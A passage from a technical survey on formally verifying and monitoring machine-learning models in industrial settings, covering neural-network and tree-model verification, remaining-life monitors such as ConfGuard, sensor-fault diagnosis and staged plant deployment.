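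A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Solvers can rule out whole groups of patterns at once, but an exact answer can still be impractical to compute for a network with 1,000 ReLUs. Many solvers can stop early and return a lower bound on the slope, and a bound of zero or more completes the proof.

### Propagating bounds

Bound propagation calculates limits on the values in each layer from the limits on the previous layer. Suppose the rule is that predicted wear is never negative. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the first ReLU in the example gives a value between 0 and 1, and the second gives a value between 0 and 0.2. The prediction therefore lies between $2\times0-3\times0.2=-0.6$ and $2\times1-0=2$.

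These limits are correct but too loose to prove the rule, since the true range is 0 to 1.6. The lower limit combines the first term's value at $t=0$ with the second term's value at $t=1$, but $t$ cannot be 0 and 1 at once.

Splitting the range at $t=0.5$ gives tighter limits on the prediction. When $t$ is at most 0.5, the second ReLU is zero, so the prediction cannot be negative. When $t$ is between 0.5 and 1, the prediction is at least $2\times0.5-3\times0.2=0.4$. The prediction is therefore never negative in either half, which proves the rule.

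Using straight lines as limits can make the split unnecessary. The second ReLU never exceeds $0.2t$ in this range, so

$$f(t)\ge 2t-3\times0.2t=1.4t\ge0.$$

The best tools use graphics processors to propagate linear bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

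### Visiting every linear region

A ReLU network is linear wherever its on-off pattern stays the same. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use this to check a network region by region:

1. Choose an input and note which ReLUs are on. This pattern defines a region.
2. Check the rule there, which is easy because the network is linear.
3. For each ReLU, solve a small linear problem to find out whether switching it leads to a neighbouring region.
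4. Move to the neighbours not yet visited, and repeat until none are left.

The example has two regions with nonzero width, which meet at $t=0.8$. In one of the paper's examples, a network with two inputs and 20 ReLUs had over a million conceivable patterns but only 91 regions. Xu and colleagues proved that the procedure visits every region within a bounded range. It can therefore list all the places where a rule fails, while a solver usually stops at one counterexample. The amount of computation grows with the number of ReLUs that switch within the range, so the method best suits small networks or narrow ranges.

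### Certified monotonic networks and what came after

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, used verification to decide when training with a penalty could stop. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign, measured at 1,024 random points drawn from the whole input range.
2. Use mixed-integer encoding to find the smallest slope anywhere in the range, or a lower bound on it.
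3. If the result is negative, increase the penalty weight and train again.

Drawing the points from the whole range matters because, in the example, about a fifth of them would lie above 0.8, where there are no data for a penalty to act on. However, the procedure does not guarantee that the final network will be accurate.

The original penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so the researchers added a small constant $c$. As printed, their formula squares the larger of $c$ and the negated slope, so it ignores violations smaller than $c$. An engineer who wants a safety margin could use $\max(0,\,c-\text{slope})^2$ instead.

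For deeper networks, they checked the layers two at a time. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. But a network can be monotone even when some pairs are not, since two falling functions in a row produce a rising one. They therefore had to train every pair to be monotone.

Changing one input at a time can miss violations. One network estimated the risk that an offender would commit another crime, and its estimate was supposed to be monotone in four of its 13 inputs. For one person, varying each of the four separately revealed no violation, but varying several together did.

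Since then, an annual competition has given researchers common file formats and test problems. In 2026 it had 13 tools and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A new version of the format for writing rules can refer to the same network twice, so researchers can state monotonicity directly as a comparison of two predictions. That year's competition included 50 such problems, based on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

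α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds and splitting, won overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent.

### Tree models for earthquake damage

Many industrial models are sums of decision trees. These suit a different kind of solver, called a satisfiability solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. To prove a rule, an engineer encodes the model itself in the formula and uses the solver to search for an input that breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the model obeys the rule throughout the range. Sharma and Wehrheim's search, described earlier, also used a solver, but with a decision tree that only approximated the model.

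*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies the method to models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a free face, such as a river bank. A simplified version has two trees and predicts sliding if their outputs add up to a positive number. With groundwater deeper than 2.5 m, the first tree gives 0.05 for strong shaking and −0.1 for weak shaking. The second gives 0.2 within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 beyond. If the rule forbids predicting sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the solver finds a violation, because strong shaking within 1 km of a free face gives $0.05+0.2=0.25$.

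The real models learned from 7,291 sites affected by the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and had four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to a free face, slope and strength of shaking. Kumar checked four rules:

- **Groundwater:** predict no sliding if groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** predict no sliding more than 2.5 km from a free face if shaking is below 0.35 g.
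- **Flat ground:** the distance rule, restricted to slopes below 0.1 percent.

The models were XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines. XGBoost adds up many trees that can combine any of the inputs. An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per input and, in some versions, terms for pairs of inputs.

| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
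| XGBoost, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three inputs monotone | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
| Boosting machine, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| Boosting machine, shaking monotone | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
| Boosting machine, all inputs monotone | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved | 67.2% |

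Ordinary testing missed some of these violations. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, testing on a grid of 1.6 billion points found no violation of the distance rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lay in a strip 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, while the grid points were about 16 metres apart. These violations matter little in practice because the strip is so narrow and lies at the edge of a threshold that engineers chose. The groundwater violations are more serious. In one counterexample, with groundwater at 5.65 m, the model predicted sliding with 91 percent confidence.

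SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs, did not expose that violation. It attributed the prediction mainly to distance, then to shaking and slope, and least to groundwater. An engineer reading this might well have found the prediction reasonable. SHAP did reveal the shaking problem, but only in a plot of many predictions.

Monotone training could not guarantee the groundwater rule because it controls only the direction of an effect. Even with all four inputs constrained, the model predicted sliding at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m, with a probability of 50.3 percent. A correction applied to the model's output could enforce this rule and the distance rule by changing the prediction to "no sliding" whenever the conditions of either rule hold. Kumar suggests such corrections as future work.

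The constraints lower the accuracy of these models by 10 to 13 percentage points. This is a large loss, since always predicting "no sliding" would be right at 58 percent of the sites. Some of it may arise because the inputs did not include soil type. Weak soil in areas of moderate shaking could make stronger shaking look safer. The loss is a reason to look for missing inputs before deciding that the constrained model is better.

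Proving the shaking rule directly, by comparing two copies of the model, took 480 seconds. Checking each of the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds, and this is sufficient because a sum of monotone trees is itself monotone. As with pairs of layers, this shortcut can fail when the model as a whole is monotone but some of its trees are not.

### A remaining-life network for aircraft bearings

The best-documented industrial case is a network from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings. Maintenance staff on the ground use its estimates. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of joint work in 2023 between the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that the project showed how engineers can use formal methods to check the stability and intended behaviour of such a network. It also concludes that the tools need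 further development to handle larger models.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) expressed stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. Stability here means that a small change in the inputs causes only a small change in the estimate. Proving these properties over the whole input range would have been too hard, so they checked the neighbourhood of each point in a test dataset, combining a form of bound propagation with simulations that searched for counterexamples. This method does not check the gaps between neighbourhoods, and they left the question of how well local proofs represent the whole range to future work.

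Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, made the problem available to other researchers. The competition version has three networks with 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from a window of time. Its properties are of three types:

| Property | What varies | What the solver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5 to 40 percent | The estimate changes little |
| Monotonicity | Shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a recorded point | The estimate moves in the right direction |
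| If-then | Inputs within stated ranges | The estimate stays within an expected range |

A proof that a model's output stays stable when at most 16 of 400 readings change does not cover a fault that distorts the whole window, such as a loose accelerometer.

The 2026 competition included 62 of these problems, with an average time limit of just under six minutes, and 11 of the 13 tools attempted them. A tool's score does not show whether the networks obey the rules, because a proof and a valid counterexample each earn 10 points. The overall ranking also combines results from 24 sets of problems in the main track, so α,β-CROWN's win is not evidence that the bearing estimates are sound.

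A talk published by MathWorks describes a method, developed by Collins Aerospace, that proves a limit on a neural network's error. It divides the input range into regions and tries to prove in each that the error stays below a threshold. The method is for functions with only a few inputs. It also needs a reference for the correct answer, which is rarely available when predicting a bearing's remaining life.

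### The worst overload in a power grid

For a capacity limit, it is often more useful to know how large a violation could be than whether one exists. If a model's output puts a load $c(\mathbf x)$ on a resource with capacity $C$, the worst-case violation over the input range $X$ is

$$\max_{\mathbf x\in X}\ \max\bigl(0,\ c(\mathbf x)-C\bigr).$$

If the small network's prediction had a limit of 1.5, its worst violation would be 0.1, at $t=0.8$. Testing can only find violations up to this size, while bound propagation gives an upper bound on the worst violation. The first calculation gave an upper bound of 2 for the prediction, so the upper bound on the violation is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. Splitting the input range would bring it closer to 0.1.

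Grid operators have to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading generators or lines. Neural networks can approximate these settings much faster than a conventional solver, but their answers may break the limits. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) calculated upper bounds on these violations for grids with 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect).

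In one of the two designs compared, a network predicts generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the remaining voltages and the line flows. Bound propagation cannot pass through the solver's repeated steps. In the other design, the network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra gives the currents. To check a line, the verification program needs only the voltages at the line's two ends.

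Giraud and colleagues also included bound propagation in the training loss. Training then reduced the worst violation over the whole range of demands, whereas an ordinary penalty would have covered only the training examples. They report substantially smaller worst-case violations with no loss of predictive performance, and describe this as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large models of this kind. "Complete" means that every limit has a proven ceiling on its violation, though the models may still exceed a limit.

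Predicted voltages may produce power flows that don't quite match demand. A generator at the same bus can absorb the difference, but at a bus with only consumers, some of them might lose power. The researchers accept a mismatch of up to 1 percent for the grid as a whole. A surplus at one bus can cancel a shortage at another in that total, so they also report the error at each bus.

The competition has a similar set of 69 power-grid problems. Its designers adjusted the permitted violations so that a simple search would not find a counterexample. A proof on one of these problems is therefore weak evidence that a grid operator would accept the remaining violations.

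### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to the stated input range. The small network obeys its rule from 0 to 0.8, but a proof for that range would not cover a plant that runs at 0.9. Kumar's proofs cover 7,289 of the 7,291 sites, because the other two had values outside the chosen limits.

The proof applies to one fixed model, including the program that prepares its inputs. Suppose the scaled force $t$ is the measured force divided by 1,000 N, and somebody changes the divisor to 800 N. A force of 700 N then gives $t=0.875$ instead of 0.7, which is in the region where the rule fails, even though the network is unchanged. Retraining or compressing the network also requires a new proof.

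Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the running model uses numbers of limited precision, so rounding can make it differ slightly from the model in the proof. Kumar rounded the thresholds in the formula to match XGBoost's 32-bit numbers and ran every counterexample on the real model. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples broke a rule on one computer but not on another. The 2026 organisers therefore specified which software would be used to check counterexamples. They also stopped letting a counterexample refute another tool's proof if it broke the rule only when a tolerance was allowed. These rounding differences are tiny compared with errors in measured wear, but they could trigger a violation in a check that has no tolerance.

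The verification program may also be wrong. In the main track of the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools together gave 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Of these, 55 came from SobolBox, which samples the network and may report that a rule holds without proving it. An engineer should check whether a tool's method can prove a rule. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

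A faulty sensor can make a correct proof irrelevant. If the true scaled force is 0.7 but the sensor reads 0.3, the small network predicts 0.06 mm of wear instead of 0.14 mm, even though it obeys the rule for the input it received. A stability proof helps with small sensor errors but provides no useful limit for a sensor that has come loose. Because the slope of this network is never steeper than 2, an error of 0.05 in the scaled force changes the prediction by at most 0.01 mm.

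A proof also cannot show that the rule itself is true. Suppose an engineer proves that a bearing model never predicts a longer remaining life when vibration rises and everything else stays the same. It follows that the model never predicts a shorter life when only vibration falls. But in the bearing described earlier, vibration fell for a time because the damage was getting worse. During that period, the drop in vibration could only raise the model's prediction or leave it unchanged, when it should have lowered it.

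## Checking predictions while the plant runs

A proof about a model does not cover a loose sensor or an unlogged tool change, so a plant also needs runtime checks.

### From input to response

A runtime check needs the new prediction, the recent predictions for the same machine, and a record of events such as tool changes, repairs, pauses and changes of product. For the wear rule, the program could take these steps:

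1. Confirm that the sensor data are complete and recent.
2. Look for a tool change since the last reading. If there was one, start a new history and require a low starting value.
3. Otherwise, calculate how far the prediction falls below the highest accepted value for this tool.
4. Compare the fall with the tolerance and choose a response.
5. Log the raw prediction, the size of the violation and the response.

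Suppose the highest accepted value is 0.24 mm and the tolerance is 0.015 mm.

| New prediction (mm) | Fall (mm) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | Accept |
| 0.235 | 0.005 | Correct: display 0.24 and log the raw value |
| 0.22 | 0.02 | Withhold: display 0.24 with its age, and wait for the next reading |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | Send to a person at once |
| 0.02, after a logged tool change | Rule does not apply | Accept and start a new history |

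Correction is suitable only for small drops in predicted wear that noise could explain, because a large correction can hide a fault, as the running maximum hid the loose force sensor. The tool keeps wearing when a prediction is withheld, so the plant also needs a fallback, such as replacing the tool after a fixed number of parts.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends that engineers specify five things for every monitored condition: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person who can resolve the event. The deadline depends on the process. If a tool's wear is 0.26 mm and grows by 0.02 mm every five minutes, it reaches the 0.30 mm limit in ten minutes, so an engineer who reads messages once an hour would see the alarm too late. According to the framework, monitors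 can also fail, for example because their data are out of date or they raise too many alerts.

Setting the threshold is often the hardest part of a runtime check. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from the car and telecommunications industries, for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). Five had trouble defining what a runtime check should measure. One objected that companies were coming to rely on the monitor instead of the model for safety, when they should rely on both. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, monitoring works only if somebody is responsible for each alarm and can act on it.

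If software chooses the response, that choice needs a check too. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), language models proposed responses to 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. With the smallest model, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios. Fixed checks on each proposed action reduced this to 7, but using a language model as the judge raised it to 15.

### Finding the cause of a violation

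If predicted wear drops from 0.24 to 0.05 mm, the person who receives the alarm has to find out why. The other signals and the machine's records can help.

| Cause | Typical evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The sensors agree with each other, but the material or settings are unusual | Use the fallback and keep the data for retraining |
| Sensor fault | One signal changes while related ones do not, or it repeats exactly the same value | Repair the sensor and distrust its recent data |
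| Missed tool change | The drop follows a pause, and every signal fits a new tool | Ask the operator, then correct the record |
| Real change in the machine | Several independent sensors agree, and the change lasts | Inspect the machine |

Some models are built on the assumption that these problems don't occur. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) states that its fault predictor relies on correctly calibrated sensors and has no separate model to detect sensor faults. It adds that unlogged interventions can make the training labels wrong.

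A single signal is sometimes not enough to identify the cause of a change. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) proved this for sudden shifts and slow drifts. If a tank's level reading rises by 5 cm, either the water rose by 5 cm or the sensor's offset changed by 5 cm. Both produce the same readings, so no analysis of those readings alone can distinguish them.

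A physical speed limit can help. If a quantity cannot change by more than $\rho$ per reading, a change of size $a$ over $m$ readings can be real only if

$$|a|\le m\rho.$$

In Klymenko's simulated tank, the level can move by at most 0.075 cm per second, or 0.75 cm in 10 seconds. A reading that rises 5 cm in 10 seconds therefore suggests a sensor fault, but the same rise over two minutes could be real.

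A slowly drifting sensor stays within the speed limit, so recognizing the drift as a sensor fault takes a second signal, such as a separate measurement of how fast the level is changing. Klymenko tested a set of standard detectors on 2,942 simulated events. With one signal, the program attributed only 2 of the 207 drifts it detected to the sensor. With the second signal, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. Across all event types, the share of detected events attributed to the correct cause rose from 91.2 to 99.0 percent.

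The program did worse on real signals. When Klymenko added artificial faults to recordings from a water-circulation rig, the program identified the cause of 84.5 percent of the events it detected, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 per hour. On the rig's own recorded anomalies, it raised 46 false alarms per hour, about four times as many as a simple threshold. Klymenko considers this rate too high for unattended use.

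A plant without a second instrument can use a soft sensor to estimate what its only instrument should read. A difference between the estimate and the actual reading can then reveal a faulty instrument, as *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) describes. The soft sensor must not depend on the instrument it is checking.

Two faults in the machine can also look alike. *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* (BahooToroody and Abaei, 2026) takes its running example from ship machinery, where a fouled cooler and a clogged filter both alter the temperatures and pressures. In one case, engineers have deliberately produced only cooler fouling in tests. They can then work out the trend in filter clogging from the records, but even with more data of the same kind, they cannot tell whether the cooler needs inspection until somebody calibrates a sensor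 independently.

A new product can also look like a failure. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied this with simulated data from a steel-rolling mill, where each product needs different settings. They warn that a model that adapts automatically to every change may learn to treat a failure as normal. Their program detects a change, adapts the model, and shows an operator how each signal's influence on the predictions has shifted. In their example, the influence of one motor current shifted as a bearing began to fail. The operator examines the raw signals and the repair history before deciding whether to stop the line.

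*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending the alarms after a genuine change in operating conditions and retraining on data from the new conditions. This makes sense only after someone has confirmed that the machine is healthy. Otherwise, the plant could switch off its alarms during a failure and train the model on the faulty data.

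### Comparing a prediction with the machine's own history

In *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, November 2026), a monitor checks predictions of remaining useful life before an AI agent uses them to order maintenance. The monitor is a fixed calculation that takes about 70 microseconds.

The underlying model never predicts more than 125 cycles, since data from a healthy engine rarely show whether 150 or 250 remain. Remaining life capped in this way cannot rise. It stays at the cap for a while, then falls by one cycle per cycle. The monitor therefore stores the last $k$ predictions it accepted and calculates what each implies for the present. If it accepted a prediction $f_i$ made $j_i$ cycles ago, remaining life should now be about $f_i-j_i$. The medians of these values give a lower and an upper reference:

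$$A^{\downarrow}=\operatorname{median}_i(f_i-j_i),\qquad A^{\uparrow}=\operatorname{median}_i\begin{cases}f_i-j_i & \text{if } f_i<c^*\\ f_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Above the level $c^*$, the engine may still be at the cap, so the prediction need not have fallen yet. Using medians keeps one bad entry from distorting the references. The score for a new prediction $f$ is

$$s=\max\bigl(q-f,\ A^{\downarrow}-f,\ f-A^{\uparrow},\ 0\bigr),$$

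where $q$ is half the width of the model's uncertainty interval, 27.89 cycles in the main experiment. The term $q-f$ is positive if the interval extends below zero, $A^{\downarrow}-f$ if the prediction has fallen too fast, and $f-A^{\uparrow}$ if it has risen. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor sends the case to a person.

For example, suppose the last five accepted predictions, made five, four, three, two and one cycles ago, were 80, 79, 81, 77 and 76 cycles, all below $c^*$. Subtracting the elapsed cycles gives present values of 75, 75, 78, 75 and 75, so both references are 75. With a history of five predictions, Arunkumar and colleagues obtained a threshold of 18.2 cycles.

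| New prediction | $q-f$ | $A^{\downarrow}-f$ | $f-A^{\uparrow}$ | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | −46.1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Accept |
| 90 | −62.1 | −15 | 15 | 15 | Accept |
| 100 | −72.1 | −25 | 25 | 25 | Send to a person |
| 50 | −22.1 | 25 | −25 | 25 | Send to a person |

The monitor accepts 90 even though remaining life cannot rise, because the threshold has to allow for ordinary prediction errors. It can also reject a correct prediction, such as the forecast in the first section that rose from 100 to 119 cycles after a reading showed only mild damage. If the earlier predictions agreed with the 100, the references would be 99 and the score 20, so a person would have to review the forecast.

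A simpler check would test only whether the prediction and its uncertainty interval stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 125 cycles. It would miss a faulty sensor reading that makes a failing machine look healthy. Suppose an engine has 15 cycles left, but a faulty sensor leads the model to predict 70. The interval around the false prediction runs from 42 to 98, so it passes the check. The correct prediction would fail because its interval runs from about −13 to 43. ConfGuard would compare 70 with recent predictions of about 15 and give it a score of about 55.

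The monitor limits the harm that tampering with the data can cause, but does not eliminate it.

### When the history goes stale

ConfGuard adds only accepted predictions to its history, which keeps bad values out of the references. But if the machine has really changed, the history becomes stale. Suppose sudden damage cuts an engine's remaining life from 75 to 40 cycles. The monitor rejects the prediction of 40 and keeps the old history. One cycle later, the references have fallen to 74 and the correct prediction to 39, so the difference is still 35. Unless the predictions drift back towards the old references, the monitor will reject every one until the engine fails.

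The same happens after a repair that extends the engine's life. The published algorithm has no input for repairs, so a plant would have to clear the history after each one. The plant should also let whoever reviews an alarm confirm the new level and restart the history from there.

A check that compares each prediction with earlier ones can miss slow faults. If a sensor drifts gradually, each slightly wrong prediction passes and becomes part of the reference for the next. An occasional inspection provides a reference that the drifting sensor cannot affect.

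### Setting the false-alarm rate

With a history of five predictions, the monitor escalated 14 percent of normal windows, although its threshold was set to give 5 percent false alarms. (A window is the 30 cycles of sensor data behind one prediction.) The threshold was the value that 95 percent of scores from many normal windows stayed below, calculated as if every prediction entered the history. In operation, rejected predictions are left out, so each rejection makes the history older and the next rejection more likely. Consecutive windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so an error in one usually recurs in the next.

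Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories. They run the monitor on each normal trajectory from start to finish, rejections included, and record the share of windows it escalates. They then multiply the original thresholds by the smallest factor $\lambda\ge1$ for which

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde L_i(\lambda)}{m+1}\le\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of trajectories and $\rho$ the target rate. $\tilde L_i(\lambda)$ is the largest share of trajectory $i$ that the monitor escalates with the factor $\lambda$ or any larger one. Larger factors must be included because a wider threshold can occasionally cause more alarms, since accepting one extra prediction changes all the later references. The 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the monitor escalates every window on the next machine.

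That 1 also means the plant needs a minimum number of trajectories. Even if the monitor never fires during calibration, the left side is $1/(m+1)$, which is at most 5 percent only if $m$ is at least 19, and at most 1 percent only if $m$ is at least 99. The table shows how many alarms the formula permits on the calibration trajectories.

| Normal trajectories | Highest average share escalated, 5% target | Highest average share escalated, 1% target |
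|---|---|---|
| 18 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 19 | 0% | Not possible |
| 50 | 3.1% | Not possible |
| 99 | 4.0% | 0% |

With 19 trajectories, the threshold has to be wide enough to raise no alarms on any of them, so the monitor may miss a lot. With fewer than 19, the method sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never fires.

The guarantee assumes that the trajectories are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new machine's trajectory could equally well have been any of those used for calibration. Windows from the same machine may depend on each other in any way. The assumption does not hold if the new machine carries heavier loads, or if the calibration trajectories stop well before failure and the new one does not. In one simulation, the researchers calibrated the monitor on machines in steady conditions and used it on machines whose conditions kept switching. The false-alarm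 rate averaged 4.0 percent over ten repetitions but reached 6.1 percent in one of them.

The main test used 100 simulated turbofan engines with 10,196 windows. The researchers split the engines in half and used each half to calibrate the monitor for the other. The target was 5 percent.

| Accepted predictions in the history | Escalated, calibrated by window | Escalated, calibrated by trajectory |
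|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 2.7 percent comes from the longest history, where calibrating on whole trajectories changed nothing. The new method made the most difference with short histories.

The target is also an average across machines. With a history of five, the monitor still escalated more than 8 percent of windows on about one engine in ten. False alarms are more common late in an engine's life, when predictions are noisier. The monitor with the longest history escalated 8 percent of windows sampled after degradation had begun. At a rate of 2.7 percent, a fleet that produces 1,000 predictions a day would need 27 reviews a day. The paper assumes each review takes half an hour, for a total of 13.5 hours of work.

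The only real machine in the study was an air-production unit from the Porto metro, with two failure episodes. Two trajectories are far too few for the guarantee, so the researchers calibrated on windows instead of whole trajectories. The monitor escalated 7.5 percent of normal windows.

### Inconsistencies that persist

ConfGuard judges each prediction separately, but a small inconsistency that lasts can be more informative than a large one that disappears. One of Klymenko's detectors adds up the evidence with a cumulative sum:

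$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+z_t-0.5),$$

where $z_t$ is the difference between the measured and expected values, divided by its normal variation. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ exceeds 8. A single spike of $z=5$ raises the sum to 4.5, which drains away over the next nine readings if they are normal. A steady difference of $z=1$ adds 0.5 each time and triggers the alarm at the 17th reading.

*Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) uses a digital twin, a software representation of the plant, to track how long violations last. The twin is a set of rules about how signals should relate to each other. For example, the flow into a tank should match the change in its level, and opening a valve should increase the flow. The program scores each violation and keeps the highest score from the last 30 readings. It also records how long each rule has been broken and in which part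 of the process. It discards alarms that don't last for a minimum number of readings, set between five and eight.

They tested the detector on two public datasets with labelled periods of deliberate interference. HAI comes from an industrial control system, and BATADAL represents a water network.

| Result | HAI (five files) | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected without memory | 0% | 0% |
| Events detected with memory | 57% on average per file | 60% |
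| False alarms with memory | 20 | 21 |
| Average delay | 77 readings | 30 readings |

Two learned detectors found nearly all the HAI events but raised 328 and 723 false alarms. The paper compares these with a figure of 4 for its own detector, the digital twin, but 4 is the average per file, and the total is 20. The digital twin still raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed many events. Its delay could also be a problem, because BATADAL's readings are hourly and a delay of 30 readings is more than a day.

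The filter that discards short alarms may explain the complete failure without memory. Taking the highest score from the last 30 readings cannot create a violation if no single reading exceeded the threshold, but it can keep a brief violation active for 30 readings, long enough to survive the filter. The HAI results are also inconsistent. The paper reports a precision (the share of flagged windows that were truly anomalous) of 24 percent for the whole dataset, but the lowest precision for any single file is 34 percent. The two figures cannot both come from the same run on the same files.

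On BATADAL, the detector used rules designed for HAI, and better rules might have helped more than a better memory. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, had an AI agent write roughly twenty formulas for the same water network, such as the relation between a pump's flow and the pressure rise across it. The agent tested each formula on normal data before using it. The resulting detector had an F1 score of 0.878, compared with 0.170 for the detector with HAI's rules. F1 combines precision with the share of anomalies found, and 1 is perfect. The two studies may have used different parts of the dataset, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When the agent could not test its formulas on data, the F1 score fell by 0.28. Each alarm also identifies the pump, tank or valve involved, so the person who receives it knows where to start looking.

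### Timing of production steps

Runtime checks can also compare how long a production step takes with how long it normally takes. An early example is *Temporal Conformance Checking at Runtime based on Time-infused Process Models* (Stertz, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma, 2020). The researchers studied a cell in which a turning machine makes parts, and a robot removes them, holds them up to an optical scanner and puts them on a tray. From past records, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each step's duration and of the gaps between steps. The program flags a new duration $x$ if

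$$z=\left|\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right|$$

exceeds a limit, typically 3. Scanning took 29.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.82, so the program would flag any scan shorter than about 24.1 seconds or longer than 35.1. It can flag a slow step while it is still running.

A step that finishes too early can also be a warning. If the cutting tool breaks, it no longer touches the metal, and machining takes less time. The researchers suggest using such a deviation to trigger an emergency stop.

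The program flagged 27 of 1,373 durations and 47 of 1,334 gaps. On one occasion the raw material was running out, which made the part lighter and slightly changed the timing of later steps. Other deviations occurred because somebody walked too close to the robot and triggered its safety stop. The paper does not report how many of the flagged deviations were real faults, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

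Unusual events in the past records can make the check less sensitive. In the first 30 records, the robot's gripping step took 40.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3 seconds, but one grip took 74.03 seconds. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, the program would accept any grip up to almost 60 seconds. Without that one record, the standard deviation would be about 1 second, and the program would flag any grip longer than about 43 seconds.

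## Validation in the plant and what standards ask for

A model can do well in every test described so far and still fail in a plant, because live data arrive late or because operators ignore its good advice and trust its bad advice. Engineers therefore introduce a model in stages and give it more influence only when the evidence from one stage justifies moving to the next.

### From recorded data to automatic action

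The table lists four stages for the wear model. The numbers are examples. A "serious fall" is a drop in predicted wear of more than 0.03 mm without a tool change.

| Stage | Who uses the prediction | Question | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Nobody in the plant | Would the model and its checks have worked on past tools? | No serious fall on 60 tools kept out of training, and no more alarms than staff can review |
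| *Shadow operation* | Nobody in the plant | Do they work on live data? | No serious fall on 299 tools, and a known cause for every alarm |
| Advisory use | An operator, who decides | Do people make good decisions with it? | Inspections show that fewer than 5 percent of tools wore past 0.30 mm |
| Automatic action | The machine's controller | Does the whole system stay safe when a part of it fails? | Return to advisory use if a limit no longer holds |

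A replay feeds old records to the model in their original order. It should use only what the plant knew at each moment. Suppose operators make 40 tool changes a week and log four of them at the end of the shift, with the correct time of the change. If the replay sorts records by the time of the change, the wear rule's exception applies to all 40. On the live system, predicted wear for those four tools drops hours before the changes are logged, so the check raises four false alarms a week. Sorting the records by time of entry would have revealed these false alarms.

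Shadow operation means running the model on live data without letting its output affect the plant. A plant that uses 30 tools a week needs about ten weeks to collect 299 tools. If none of them has a serious fall, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of tools with a serious fall is 1 percent. If one does, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and the test must reach a total of 473 tools with no further fall to lower it to 1 percent. The engineer should decide in advance whether to test 299 tools and allow no falls or test 473 and allow one. An engineer who plans for 299 and extends the test only after seeing a fall would pass a model with a true rate of 1 percent about 7.6 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent.

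When a model only gives advice, the operator is part of the system under test. A person in the loop does not always reduce risk, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its example is a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, not knowing the road is icy. Similarly, an operator who can't see why the model recommends an early tool change may overrule it.

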